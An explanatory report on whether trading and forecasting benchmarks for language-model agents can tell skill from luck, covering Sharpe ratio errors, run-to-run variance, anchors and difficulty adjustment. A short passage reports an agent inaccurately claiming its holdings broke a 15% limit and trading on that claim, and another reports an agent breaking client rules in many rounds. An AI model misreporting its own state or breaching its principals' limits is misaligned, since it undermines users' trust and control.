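Rewriting the instructions raised returns in two of the three months for the agent with tools, which could search for prices and news and run code. It lowered returns in all three months for the agent without tools. The agent with tools did worse with rewritten instructions in April 2025, when the market fell sharply and then recovered. Lessons from the fall may have made it too cautious during the recovery, or the difference may be chance, since each month has only about 20 trading days.

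## Telling skill from luck in noisy outcomes

An agent that beats the market for a month may be skilful or lucky, and even a somewhat longer test often isn't enough to tell. Yu and colleagues tested 21 models, which all traded on the same 50 days from 18 August to 24 October 2025. Their published results are detailed enough to estimate how much of the ranking could be due to luck.

### Twenty-one models in two markets

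The fifteen companies in *LiveTradeBench* ranged from Apple and Nvidia to Coca-Cola and Exxon Mobil. On Polymarket, the agents bought "Yes" or "No" contracts on ten questions, such as whether the US would have a recession in 2025. In both markets they read only the titles and summaries of news articles. The table shows the models with the four highest and four lowest Sharpe ratios on shares.

| Model | Return, shares | Sharpe ratio, shares | Return, Polymarket | Sharpe ratio, Polymarket |
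|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.25% | 2.64 | −33.69% | −1.74 |
| o3 | 6.04% | 2.57 | −54.84% | −3.68 |
| GPT-5 | 5.31% | 2.19 | −23.96% | −0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5.15% | 2.18 | 1.63% | 0.43 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.45% | 0.72 | −40.32% | −2.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.10% | 0.72 | −22.40% | −0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.95% | 0.61 | −35.15% | −1.65 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 1.78% | 0.60 | −57.62% | −1.81 |

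All 21 models made money on shares, with an average return of 3.6%. On Polymarket, 17 lost money and the average return was −22.1%. The best model on Polymarket, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gained 20.54%, but its Sharpe ratio on shares was only average. The results table has no simple baseline, such as a portfolio with equal amounts of all fifteen shares, so readers can't tell from it whether 3.6% was a good return.

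A few of the Polymarket figures look contradictory. For example, DeepSeek-R1 lost 13.19% but had a positive Sharpe ratio of 0.14. This can happen because the ratio uses the average daily return. An agent that gains 50% one day and loses 40% the next has an average daily return of 5% but has lost 10% of its money, since 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9.

### The standard error of a Sharpe ratio

Yu and colleagues give no standard errors for these ratios, but a general formula supplies rough ones. A Sharpe ratio is an average divided by a standard deviation, so it is the t-statistic of an ordinary significance test in different units, as *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (2026) notes. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, worked out how far chance tends to move it. For independent returns over T days, *Optimal Dynamic Strategies on Gaussian Returns* (2019) gives Lo's formula as

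standard error = √((1 + SR²/2) / T),

where SR is the ratio for a single day.

GPT-4.1's yearly ratio of 2.64 corresponds to a daily ratio of 2.64 / 15.9 = 0.166. Over 50 days, the standard error is √(1.014 / 50) = 0.142, or about 2.3 in yearly terms. For Qwen3-235B Thinking, the lowest-ranked model, it is about 2.2. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.8 to 7.1 for GPT-4.1 and from −3.8 to 5.0 for Qwen3-235B Thinking, so either model might do worse than cash in the long run. *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* also suggests that true yearly ratios are unlikely to be much above 2.5, so luck probably explains part of GPT-4.1's result.

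The standard error of a yearly ratio is roughly 1/√Y after Y years of trading. An agent with a true ratio of 0.5 would have to trade for (1.96 / 0.5)² ≈ 15 years before its expected ratio was 1.96 standard errors above zero.

Few tests last nearly that long. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) audited 91 papers on trading with language models. Among the 75 that included a trading test, the median window was 12 months, and a quarter were six months or shorter. Over 12 months, the standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio is about 1, so half of these tests could not reliably distinguish a ratio below about 2 from zero. Just over half also deducted no trading costs.

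When researchers try many strategies and publish the best one, skill is even harder to tell from luck. Over one year, the best of 20 independent strategies with no skill has an average Sharpe ratio of about 1.9. Readers therefore need to know how many strategies the researchers tried, but Zhang found that most papers that report a number of trials count repeated runs instead.

Lo's formula is only a guide, and it is less accurate for agents that keep changing their holdings. Lo also warns that multiplying a monthly Sharpe ratio by √12 does not generally give the right yearly ratio. Converting daily ratios has the same problem if one day's return helps predict the next.

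### The best and worst of 21

The models in *LiveTradeBench* traded in the same market, which makes comparisons between them more precise. On 10 October, for example, Tesla fell by more than 5% and every agent lost money. Yu and colleagues don't report the correlation between the models' daily returns. If it was 0.9, the pairing formula gives a standard error of about √(2 × 0.1) × 2.25 ≈ 1.0 for the difference between two Sharpe ratios. The difference of 2.04 between GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking would then be about two standard errors.

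That would be just enough for statistical significance if a tester had picked these two models in advance. But they are the highest and lowest of 21, and some gap between the extremes is inevitable even if all the models are equally good. *A post hoc test on the Sharpe ratio* (2019) gives a test for this situation. For k strategies observed over n days, with correlation ρ between their returns, the gap between the best and worst daily ratios must exceed

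√((1 − ρ) / n) × q,

where q depends on k and is about 5 for 21 strategies. With ρ = 0.9 and n = 50, the threshold is about 3.6 in yearly terms. Equally skilled models would have an average gap of about 2.7, which is more than the 2.04 that Yu and colleagues observed.

The gap would be significant only if the correlation were above roughly 0.97. That is possible, because all the agents bought the same fifteen shares and could not bet on prices falling. On Polymarket the gap was much wider (7.64), and a correlation above about 0.55 would make it significant. But prices there can jump on a single news report, so a formula that assumes normally distributed returns is less reliable. Ledoit and Wolf (2008) recommend estimating the error of a difference by resampling the actual daily returns, which anyone with the full record could do.

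A tester should also expect the winner to do worse next time than it just did. *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* discusses the James–Stein estimator, which moves every score towards the average, and further when the scores are noisier. With a correlation of 0.9, luck alone would give the 21 share-market ratios a standard deviation of about 0.71 around their average, which is more than the actual 0.63. The estimator would therefore move all the models to the average ratio of 1.43 and predict no advantage for GPT-4.1.

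### General ability and trading results

LMArena ranks models by people's votes on which of two anonymous answers is better. Yu and colleagues found that models' LMArena scores had a correlation of 0.054 with their performance trading shares and −0.38 with their performance on Polymarket. They conclude that a model with high general ability does not necessarily trade well.

With only 21 models, the 95% confidence intervals for the correlation are about −0.4 to 0.5 for shares and −0.7 to 0.1 for Polymarket, so the results are compatible with a moderate positive correlation on shares but with at most a weak positive one on Polymarket.

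Noise also pulls correlations towards zero. Let R₁ be the share of the variation in one score that reflects real differences between the models, and R₂ the same share for the other score. If the errors in the two scores are unrelated, then on average

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(R₁R₂).

If LMArena scores contained no noise and a quarter of the variation in trading results reflected skill, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.6 × √0.25 = 0.3. If the trading results were all luck, any true correlation would appear as roughly zero. A correlation of 0.054 may therefore mean that general ability doesn't help with trading, or that 50 days are too few to measure trading ability.

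The same applies to their finding that performance was almost uncorrelated between the two markets, since both scores are noisy. They also write that reasoning models such as o3 did not trade better than others, but o3 came second on shares.

### Trading on old decisions

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the agents were guessing. They recalculated each agent's daily returns using its holdings from 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 days earlier. They argue that if the agent's decisions were random, this delay should make no systematic difference to returns.

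On Polymarket, the delay lowered the average return by about 2 percentage points. On shares, a two-day delay raised the average return by 0.03%, and longer delays lowered it. Yu and colleagues conclude that the agents do not act randomly.

However, all 21 models faced the same sequence of prices and news. On 13 October, most of them bought contracts on a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine after two pieces of seemingly hopeful news, but the price hardly moved. On 17 October, most bought more after Volodymyr Zelenskyy visited the White House, and the price rose the next day. The second purchase looks well timed, but it is one event no matter how many models are tested. The published range around the average return shows only how much the models differed from each other, not how much the result might differ in another 50 days.

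A separate problem is that the paper's formula includes only 50 − 2k days, or 18 days when k = 16. An agent that earns 3.6% in 50 days earns about 1.3% in 18 days at the same rate, so it would appear to lose 2.3 percentage points through the delay even if its timing had no value. The shorter period can't explain the result on Polymarket, where most agents were losing money and fewer days should have made their returns look better.

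In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) replayed three periods in the US stock market, a rally, a long decline and a crash, in 91 runs with six models. Wang compared each of the agents' decisions with random shares from the same sector on the same day and found that the agents' choices did no better.

Wang also divided each return into two parts. *Beta* measures how strongly a portfolio moves with the market, and *alpha* is the average return that market movements don't explain. An agent with 80% of its money in an index fund and the rest in cash has a beta of 0.8 and an alpha of zero. If the market rises by 10%, the agent gains about 8% without any skill at choosing investments. In the typical run, exposure to the market and to broad investment styles accounted for 78% of the return, and no run had a significant alpha.

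A lack of significance alone would be weak evidence that the models have no skill, since short tests often miss real skill. The comparison with random shares is more informative because it uses every decision and removes most of what the market and the sector contributed. For *LiveTradeBench*, it suggests that the positive returns on shares may have come more from a rising market than from the models' choices. In Wang's test, two runs of the same model ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. That is more than the 4.5-point gap between the best and worst models on shares in *LiveTradeBench*, though the time windows differ.

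### How many forecasts are enough

A forecasting test also needs a large sample. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, calculate its size for a test in which agents forecast about seven Polymarket questions per round. They measure an agent's edge on a question by subtracting its Brier score from the market's:

edge = (b − x)² − (p − x)²,

where b is the market price, p is the agent's forecast and x is the outcome, 1 or 0. A positive edge means the agent was more accurate than the market.

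If the event's true probability is q, the expected edge is (b − q)² − (p − q)². For a calibrated forecaster whose forecast p equals q, the second term is zero, so the expected edge is the squared distance between the forecast and the price. The standard deviation of the edge is

2 |p − b| √(q(1 − q)).

Suppose the market price is 60% and the agent forecasts 80%. The agent's edge, the market's squared error minus its own, is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12 if the event happens and 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28 if it doesn't. If the agent is right about the probability, its expected edge is 0.8 × 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.28 = 0.04, the square of the 0.2 gap between the two forecasts. The standard deviation is 0.16, four times as large, so a single question provides very little evidence of skill.

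To find the sample size, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov allow a 5% chance of detecting an edge when there is none and require an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The first condition means that the average edge in the sample must be at least 1.645 standard errors above zero. The second means that the true edge must be another 0.842 standard errors higher, or 2.487 in total. They assume events with a probability of about 50% and forecasts that differ from the price by 15 percentage points. The standard deviation is then 2 × 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.15, and detecting an edge of 0.02 requires

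2.487 × 0.15 / √n = 0.02,

which gives n ≈ 348, or 50 rounds. Halving the edge to 0.01 quadruples the number to 1,392.

These figures keep the distance from the price at 15 points whatever the edge is. A forecaster with correct probabilities would have an edge of 0.0225 at that distance and 0.01 at 10 points. Forecasts closer to the price are less noisy, so this forecaster would need only about 620 questions to demonstrate an edge of 0.01. The figure of 1,392 is for an agent that differs from the price partly because of its own errors, which reduce its edge and add noise.

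The calculation also treats questions as independent. If all seven questions in a round are about whether the same party will win in different states, and the agent thinks the market underrates that party, it will probably do well on most of them or badly on most of them. If the edges within a round have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of their average rises by a factor of 1 + 6 × 0.3 = 2.8. The 350 forecasts then contain as much information as 125 independent ones, and the test needs about 140 rounds instead of 50. If the seven edges were always identical, it would need about 350 rounds. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov recommend standard errors that allow for such clusters.

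The paper includes a leaderboard with names such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, but its results come from a simulation. Although the introduction mentions a live evaluation, the names are placeholders and live results will follow, according to the results section. In the simulation, three agents based their forecasts on the true probabilities rather than the market price. After about 350 forecasts, their edges were between 0.003 and 0.005, and none was significant. This illustrates how a test of this size can miss small advantages, but it provides no evidence about any real model.

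### Why profit is a poor measure of forecasting

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. The agents made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes and could put at most 15% of their account into one market. From 9 February, they also traded with real money on Polymarket. The win rates in the table cover positions held until the outcome was known.

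| Model | Return, Kalshi | Win rate, Kalshi | Return, Polymarket | Win rate, Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 30.9% | −0.09% | 10.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | −20.0% | 51.9% | −1.85% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 48.0% | −0.42% | 43.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 41.0% | −2.68% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 28.8% | −1.81% | 14.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 15.4% | 0.00% | No trades |

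The average loss on Polymarket was only 1.1%. But the losses on the two sites are not directly comparable, because the agents traded for a shorter time on Polymarket, chose their own markets there, and in one case made no trades.

Agents with higher win rates did not always have better returns. On Polymarket, Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled positions but lost 1.85%, while GLM-4.7 won 10.5% and almost broke even. Win rate doesn't account for the price paid for each position. An agent that pays 90 cents per contract for events with an 85% chance of happening wins 85% of the time but loses an average of 5 cents per contract. An agent that pays 5 cents for events with a 10% chance loses 90% of the time but doubles its money on average.

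Profit also depends on the size of each bet, so two agents with identical forecasts can end with very different amounts of money. Suppose two agents each start with $1,000 and correctly give each of 50 events a 60% chance when the market price is 50 cents. Each bet either doubles the stake or loses it. One agent always stakes 20% of its money and the other always stakes half. If 30 of the events happen, as expected, the first agent ends with 1,000 × 1.2³⁰ × 0.8²⁰ ≈ $2,740 and the second ends with 1,000 × 1.5³⁰ × 0.5²⁰ ≈ $180.

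An agent's profit also depends on when it sells. The agents in *Prediction Arena* sold between 51% and 83% of their positions before the outcome was known, and Zhang and colleagues found that these sales were generally less profitable than waiting. An agent that buys at 40 cents and sells at 30 loses money even if the event later happens. Each trade also costs money. If a contract costs 50 cents to buy and can be sold for only 48, an agent that buys it and immediately sells it loses 2 cents.

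The result can depend on the day the test ends. On 6 February, after 17 days of correct predictions, Grok 4.20 was 15.5% ahead. Five days later, its account fell 9% in about five hours when several related positions settled against it, and it finished the test 20% down. For each of the six models, 71% to 97% of settled positions concerned the weather, so the 700 settled positions contain far fewer than 700 independent results. Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences between the models to skill rather than luck, but they report no significance tests.

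A Brier score avoids the choices of bet size and timing, because it depends only on the forecast and the outcome. It is nevertheless closely related to profit. The edge from *Foresight Arena* can be rewritten as

edge = 2(p − b)(x − b) − (p − b)².

The first term is the profit, before fees, from buying 2(p − b) contracts at the market price and holding them until the question resolves. If 2(p − b) is negative, the bet is against the event. The second term is a penalty for disagreeing with the market. Testers can therefore apply the same betting rule to every agent and calculate what its forecasts would have earned.

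The formula also shows how an agent can make money with forecasts that are worse than the market's. Suppose the price is 60%, the true probability is 65% and the agent forecasts 80%. The agent is right to buy, and earns an average of 5 cents per contract. But its forecast is further from the true probability than the price is, so its expected edge in Brier score is 2 × 0.2 × 0.05 − 0.2² = −0.02. Profit is still the relevant measure for choosing an agent to trade with real money, as long as the test is long enough, but the Brier score is better for choosing one to supply probabilities.

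### Scoring how agents work

Testers can also examine an agent's decisions instead of waiting for enough returns to tell skill from luck. In *LIVEMACE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) had five models trade shares and cryptocurrencies with simulated money at live prices from 13 April to 13 May 2026. They tested each model as a basic agent and in versions that added a large set of tools, a memory that lasted between decisions, a list of trading rules, or a team of specialist agents. They scored how well the agents used each addition.

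Every day they ranked the models twice, once by return and once by process score, both measured since the start of the test, and counted how often two models swapped places in each ranking. The last column gives an estimate of how many swaps in the return ranking would occur by luck alone.

| Version | Models ranked | Swaps, return | Swaps, process score | Swaps expected from luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
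| Tools | 4 | 21 | 0 | 17 |
| Memory | 5 | 19 | 5 | 24 |
| Rules | 5 | 19 | 8 | 29 |
| Team of agents | 4 | 29 | 2 | 17 |
| Total | | 88 | 15 | 87 |

The estimates, which are not from Zhao and colleagues, assume that all the models are equally skilled and that the daily difference between two models' returns is random and independent of the day before. Two such models would change places about 2.9 times in a month. The actual total of 88 changes is almost exactly what luck would produce, although small differences in skill would barely change the expected total. The process rankings changed far less often, so they must reflect lasting differences between the models.

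The best model also differed between the two kinds of score. With the large set of tools, Grok 4.20 earned the highest return, 7.79%, but had the lowest tool-use score.

However, a stable score isn't necessarily valid. Zhao and colleagues chose what their tool score measures and how to weight it, giving 55% of the weight to a language model's judgment and the rest to automatic checks, such as whether the tool calls were valid. GPT-5.4 ranked first on this score, but Qwen3-Max ranked first on the language model's judgment alone. The order of the top two therefore depends on the weights, however stable it is from day to day.

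The collaboration score has a similar problem. It reliably measures how much the main agent consults a variety of specialists and uses their evidence, but not whether doing so helps. GPT-5.4 relied almost entirely on one specialist, so it scored 0.265, compared with 0.806 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Yet GPT-5.4's return was 2.45 percentage points higher with the team than without it. The gain may have been luck, but relying on one specialist may also have been sensible.

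Returns could validate process scores if they were precise enough, for example by showing that agents with higher scores earn more over several years. A test of five models over 30 days can't show that. If testers use process scores because returns are too noisy, the returns will usually also be too noisy to check those scores.

Some process measures need no such check. Wang found that adding one rule about holding cash to an agent's instructions reduced the share of its money in stocks by an average of 30.3 percentage points, and the share fell in all six paired runs. This shows that the agent follows the rule, whether or not the rule is profitable. If a client forbids putting more than 15% of a portfolio into one asset, an agent that does so has failed even if it makes money. In the version with rules, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both earned about 5.7%, but GPT-5.4 obeyed all the strict rules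 in 68% of its decision rounds, compared with 88% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

An agent's mistake can go unnoticed when it breaks no rules. On 19 April, DeepSeek-V3.2 reported that two of its holdings had exceeded the 15% limit and sold some of each, although neither had exceeded it. The program that checked the trades found no violation before or after the sales, and Zhao and colleagues discovered the error only by comparing the agent's explanation with its portfolio.

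## Comparing models fairly across runs and dates

When Wang replayed the same weeks of the stock market to the same model twice, the two accounts ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. Part of the gap between any two models is therefore due to random variation between runs. Another part depends on which weeks they traded, and repeating the runs over the same weeks does not remove it.

### The parts of a score

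Let yᵢⱼₖ be the score of model i in window j on run k. It can be written as a sum:

yᵢⱼₖ = μ + mᵢ + wⱼ + gᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼₖ.

Here μ is the average score over all models and windows. The model effect mᵢ is how much better model i is than average, which is what the tester wants to know. The window effect wⱼ is how much window j raises or lowers every model's score, for example because share prices rose. The interaction gᵢⱼ is how well window j suits model i in particular. The noise eᵢⱼₖ is the variation in score when the same model is run on the same window again.

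Suppose one model always keeps 90% of its money in shares and another keeps 50%. If the market rises by 10%, the first model wins by 4 points, and if it falls by 10%, the first model loses by 4 points. A tester who repeats both runs a hundred times using only the rising market will find the same 4-point lead every time, because the lead comes from the interaction between the model and the market's direction, which repeated runs don't change.

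If two models share a window, wⱼ appears in both scores and cancels when the tester subtracts one from the other, as in the earlier pairing formula. Let G be the standard deviation of the interaction and E that of the noise. With W shared windows and R runs per model in each,

standard error of the difference = √(2G²/W + 2E²/(WR)).

R appears only in the second term, so repeated runs reduce only the noise. More windows reduce both terms. The table uses assumed values of 3 points for the interaction and 2 points for the noise. The first row, where the models don't share a window, also includes an assumed window effect of 10 points.

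| Windows | Runs per model in each window | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| One for each model, at different times | 10 | 14.8 |
| 1 shared | 1 | 5.1 |
| 1 shared | 10 | 4.3 |
| 1 shared | 1,000 | 4.2 |
| 10 shared | 1 | 1.6 |
| 10 shared | 10 | 1.4 |

Ten runs in one window use about as much computing as one run in each of ten windows, but the resulting error is more than twice as large.

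A tester with only one window can't see this error. The ten runs vary only because of noise, so the tester would calculate a standard error of √(2 × 2²/10), or 0.9 points, but the true standard error is 4.3. Two equally good models would then look significantly different in about two thirds of windows.

With several windows, the tester doesn't need to know G or E. They can calculate one difference per window and divide the standard deviation of those differences by √W to get the standard error of the mean difference. This works because the differences already include both the interaction and the noise.

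Extra runs can still be worthwhile when windows are expensive. If adding a window costs c times as much as adding one run of each model, the most efficient number of runs per window is (E/G)√c. With the figures above and c = 20, that is about three runs.

The windows also have to cover different market conditions. Ten consecutive weeks from the same rally would all favour the model that takes more risk. If the interactions were correlated at 0.5 between weeks, the standard error for ten windows with one run each would be 3.3 points instead of 1.6.

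### How much repeated runs differ

Trading results seem to vary a lot between runs. In *AlphaForgeBench*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2026) report that the same model, run several times on the same recorded prices, made very different trades with very different returns, even at temperature 0. Models also often bought immediately after selling, or sold immediately after buying, and instructions to hold each position for a minimum time did not fully prevent this.

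Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to the form of the task. At each step the model assesses the latest figures afresh and must choose "buy", "hold" or "sell", so a tiny price change can reverse its decision. They conclude that many existing trading tests are too unreliable to compare models.

Zhang and colleagues address this by having the model write a trading strategy as a program. Some of the 903 tasks give complete rules to code, while others give only a goal, such as limiting losses. The program reads daily prices and decides when to invest and when to hold cash. A backtest then runs it on seven assets, including cryptocurrencies and US shares. The same program always earns the same return on the same prices, so the only remaining noise comes from writing the program. They measure this noise by having each model write the program several times.

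Testing a fixed trading program on historical prices makes results much easier to reproduce, but it tests a different skill. A program that reads only prices can't respond to news as a live agent can. Because the prices are historical, a model may also remember which strategies would have worked. Results still depend on how well the strategy suits the period, since a program that follows trends will do well in any period that has them. Noise makes a single run of a live agent unreliable, but testers can also deal with that by averaging several runs.

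Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, measured how often agents reach the same conclusion when given the same data again. Each agent received 40 simulated datasets, three times each. Each dataset contained 700 months of returns and eight series that might help predict them. Half the datasets had no signal, and the rest had a weak one. For each dataset, the agent built a forecasting model and judged whether that model would beat the historical average.

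| Agent | All three runs agreed, no signal | All three runs agreed, weak signal | Share of variance due to the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 85% | 26% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 85% | 70% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 70% | 70% | 46% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45% | 15% | Not given |

New datasets reduce variance more than repeated runs do, even for Terra, the noisiest of the three commercial agents. For Terra, 46% of the variance in a single decision came from the run and the other 54% from the dataset. Running Terra three times on one dataset would therefore lower the variance of its average to 0.54 + 0.46/3, or 69% of the original, while running it once on each of three datasets would lower it to 33%.

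The wording of the instructions can matter as much as either. In a separate experiment, Liu added one sentence saying that earlier research had found a real signal, or that a signal was very unlikely. Terra reported more often than Opus that it could beat the average, by 2 percentage points after the sceptical sentence, 22 points with no added sentence and 26 points after the optimistic one. Running a single prompt many times doesn't show testers how far a gap between models depends on that prompt. They can test several wordings, as they would several windows.

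A simulation lets testers repeat a whole market. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on running an online wholesale shop based on real listings from Alibaba.com. Each time the agent ends a day, buyers choose among sellers, competitors change their prices and shipments move, whatever the agent has done.

The models' average final net worth ranged from $20,856 to $188,488. About 51% of the runs lost money, and only four models kept at least their starting capital in every run. The best strategy programmed by human experts, using only information available to the agents, earned more than twice the best model's average. Such a strategy is a useful reference because it faces the same market and makes the same decisions every time.

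Even in a simulation, repeated runs can give false confidence in a ranking. Testers sometimes check a ranking by splitting each model's runs into two halves and correlating the results. Suppose all the models are equally good on average across markets, the interaction between model and market has a standard deviation of 3 points, and the noise in each run has a standard deviation of 2. If all ten of each model's runs take place in one simulated market, the correlation between the two halves will be about 9/(9 + 4/5), or 0.92, even though the ranking doesn't predict results in other markets. Changing the random seed that generates the market, as well as the agent's seed, would reveal this.

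### Alpha Arena

In autumn 2025, the research company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrencies. The contest, Alpha Arena, lasted 17 days and each model had one account, so in the equation above there is one window and one run per model.

In Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, six models traded *perpetual futures* in six cryptocurrencies, including Bitcoin. These contracts let a trader use borrowed money to bet on a price rising or falling. Each model had the same prompt and, every two to three minutes, received prices, trading volumes and the state of its account, but no news.

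Borrowing greatly increases the role of luck. On 19 October, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about $10,260 in its account and bought contracts on roughly $67,000 worth of Bitcoin. A 1% fall in the price would have cost it 6.5% of its money. Instead the price rose, and within 16 hours the trade had earned about $1,840 before fees.

Published figures for the final balances differ. The table compares balances derived from Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* with those posted by Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, and reported in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

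| Model | Final balance, Protos | Final balance, founder's post |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,232 | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | $5,799 |
| Grok 4 | $5,469 | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | $4,126 |

ForkLog notes that the figures on Nof1's website also differed from the founder's. The two lists put Grok and Gemini in opposite order. They may show balances from different times, since accounts with this much borrowing can change a lot within hours. The returns in Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) match those from Protos almost exactly.

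Bitcoin returned roughly 0% over the period, according to The Asset, so the winner did not simply benefit from a rising market, but it may have been lucky. By 27 October, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek had both about doubled their money. *Zero alpha* (Ross, 2025) simulated random trading in the same currencies with similar borrowing, and about 10% of the random accounts did as well as the best model had done by then. With six independent random accounts, the chance that at least one would do that well is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. The models' accounts were not independent, which would lower this figure, but their early success was still weak evidence of skill.

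Nof1 listed the short period, the small sample and the influence of the prompt as flaws in its contest, and did not present the result as proof of which model trades best. Rankings had also varied between trial runs, so it gave more weight to habits that recurred in those trials, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely betting on prices falling and Qwen3-Max usually taking the largest positions. Thousands of decisions are better evidence of such habits than one final balance is of skill. However, all the trials took place within a few weeks, and the habits may depend on the prompt.

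A second contest, called Season 1.5, began on 20 November 2025 and lasted about two weeks. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that eight models traded contracts on US technology shares in four competitions, with $10,000 per model in each. One competition required defensive trading, and another showed the models how their rivals were doing. Only six of the 32 accounts made a profit, and all 32 together lost about a third of the money.

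Grok 4.20 did best, returning 34.59% in the competition where models could see their rivals but only 12.11% across all four competitions, according to Sina. Under the same prompt, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418. Qwen3-Max had made only 43 trades in the whole first season, but the assets, prompt and market had all changed since then, so nobody can tell which of them caused the difference.

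The four competitions used different sets of instructions but ran during the same two weeks. They help show whether a model's result depends on its instructions, but not whether it would do as well in another market. Nof1 plans a longer second season and comparisons with simple strategies such as buying and holding, but that season had not started by late November 2026.

### Models that enter at different dates

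Qwen3-Max finished first with $12,232, but it had about $20,000 on 27 October, so it lost about 39% in the last week. A model that joined on 27 October with $10,000 and copied all of Qwen3-Max's positions in proportion would have finished fourth, with about $6,100.

The simplest solution is to start all the models together. In a continuing test, that means closing every account at the end of each window and giving every model, old or new, the same starting balance for the next. Otherwise, an agent that has lost most of its money faces different choices from one that has just joined. The tester compares two models only on the windows they share.

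If two models share no windows, the tester can compare them through an *anchor*, a third model tested in both of their windows. Suppose an older model averaged a Brier score of 0.16 on spring questions and a newer one averaged 0.19 on autumn questions. The older model has the better raw score, but if the anchor scored 0.15 in spring and 0.20 in autumn, the autumn questions were probably about 0.05 harder. The older model did 0.01 worse than the anchor and the newer one did 0.01 better, so the newer one is ahead by 0.02.

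Anchors add their own error, because a window may favor the anchor too. With the earlier figures and ten runs per model, the standard error for comparing two models in separate windows is 14.8 points without an anchor, 6.1 with one anchor and 4.7 with the average of five anchors. It would be 4.3 if both models ran in the same window.

Real results show how much the choice of anchor can matter. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) tested a forecasting agent called BLF against other agents on questions from two ForecastBench rounds. Grok 4.20 entered only the first round, and Foresight-32B entered only the second. Scores are on the Brier Index, where higher is better.

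| Forecaster | 26 October 2025 | 9 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| BLF | 71.9 | 74.9 |
| Cassi | 71.0 | 70.8 |
| Market prices and past frequencies | 69.0 | 70.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 70.5 | Did not enter |
| Foresight-32B | Did not enter | 69.3 |

Grok's score is 1.2 points higher than Foresight's. With BLF as the anchor, the second round was 3.0 points easier, so Grok's adjusted lead is 4.2 points. The lead is 1.0 with Cassi as the anchor and 3.0 with the simple baseline of prices and past frequencies. Grok is ahead with all three anchors, but its lead varies by 3.2 points depending on the anchor, which is more than the raw gap of 1.2.

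Murphy estimates that question difficulty accounts for 62% of the variance in performance, and therefore compares agents only on questions they have in common. BLF's average over both rounds was 2.8 points above Grok's score. On the questions both answered, its lead was 1.4 points and was not statistically significant.

A simple rule or a market price makes a convenient anchor because no developer can update or withdraw it, and it adds no run-to-run noise. But how well it does relative to the agents can still depend heavily on the evaluation window. A fund that always holds shares does very well in a rally, so every cautious agent evaluated during that rally will look poor beside it.

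### ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment

ForecastBench extends the idea of anchors to everyone on its leaderboard. It originally ranked forecasters by their ordinary Brier scores, which Bastani and colleagues say worked while everyone answered the same questions. As new models began to answer new questions, the organisers started to adjust for difficulty. The adjustment treats forecaster i's Brier score on question q as

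Bᵢ,q = aᵢ + d_q + error,

where aᵢ measures the forecaster and d_q the difficulty of the question. This is called a *two-way fixed effects* model. It is the earlier equation with questions in place of windows, and with the interaction and the noise combined in the error.

For questions generated from datasets, ForecastBench estimates all the values of a and d together. A question counts as difficult if forecasters scored worse on it than they usually do. For market questions, the main leaderboard measures difficulty directly by the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due:

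d_q = (price − outcome)².

A forecaster's adjusted score is the average of Bᵢ,q − d_q over the questions it answered, plus a constant. The constant is the same for every forecaster and only returns the scores to a familiar scale. The leaderboard then converts the adjusted scores to the Brier Index.

The superforecasters scored 0.083 on their 57 resolved market questions, and the price scored 0.100 on the same questions, so their average difference is −0.017. The constant is 0.077, the price's average score on a wider set of questions, so their adjusted score is 0.060. This is equivalent to assuming that they would have beaten the price by the same 0.017 on the wider set.

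That assumption may be too generous, because the price was more accurate on the wider set, which leaves less room to improve on it. If the superforecasters' error were always 17% smaller than the price's, their score on the wider set would be 0.83 × 0.077, or 0.064. *Item response theory* (IRT), which psychologists use to analyse exams, is a more flexible approach. *An IRT forecasting model* allows events to differ in both difficulty and discrimination, meaning how well they separate good forecasters from poor ones. A coin toss is hard to predict but has no discrimination, because nobody can do better than 50%.

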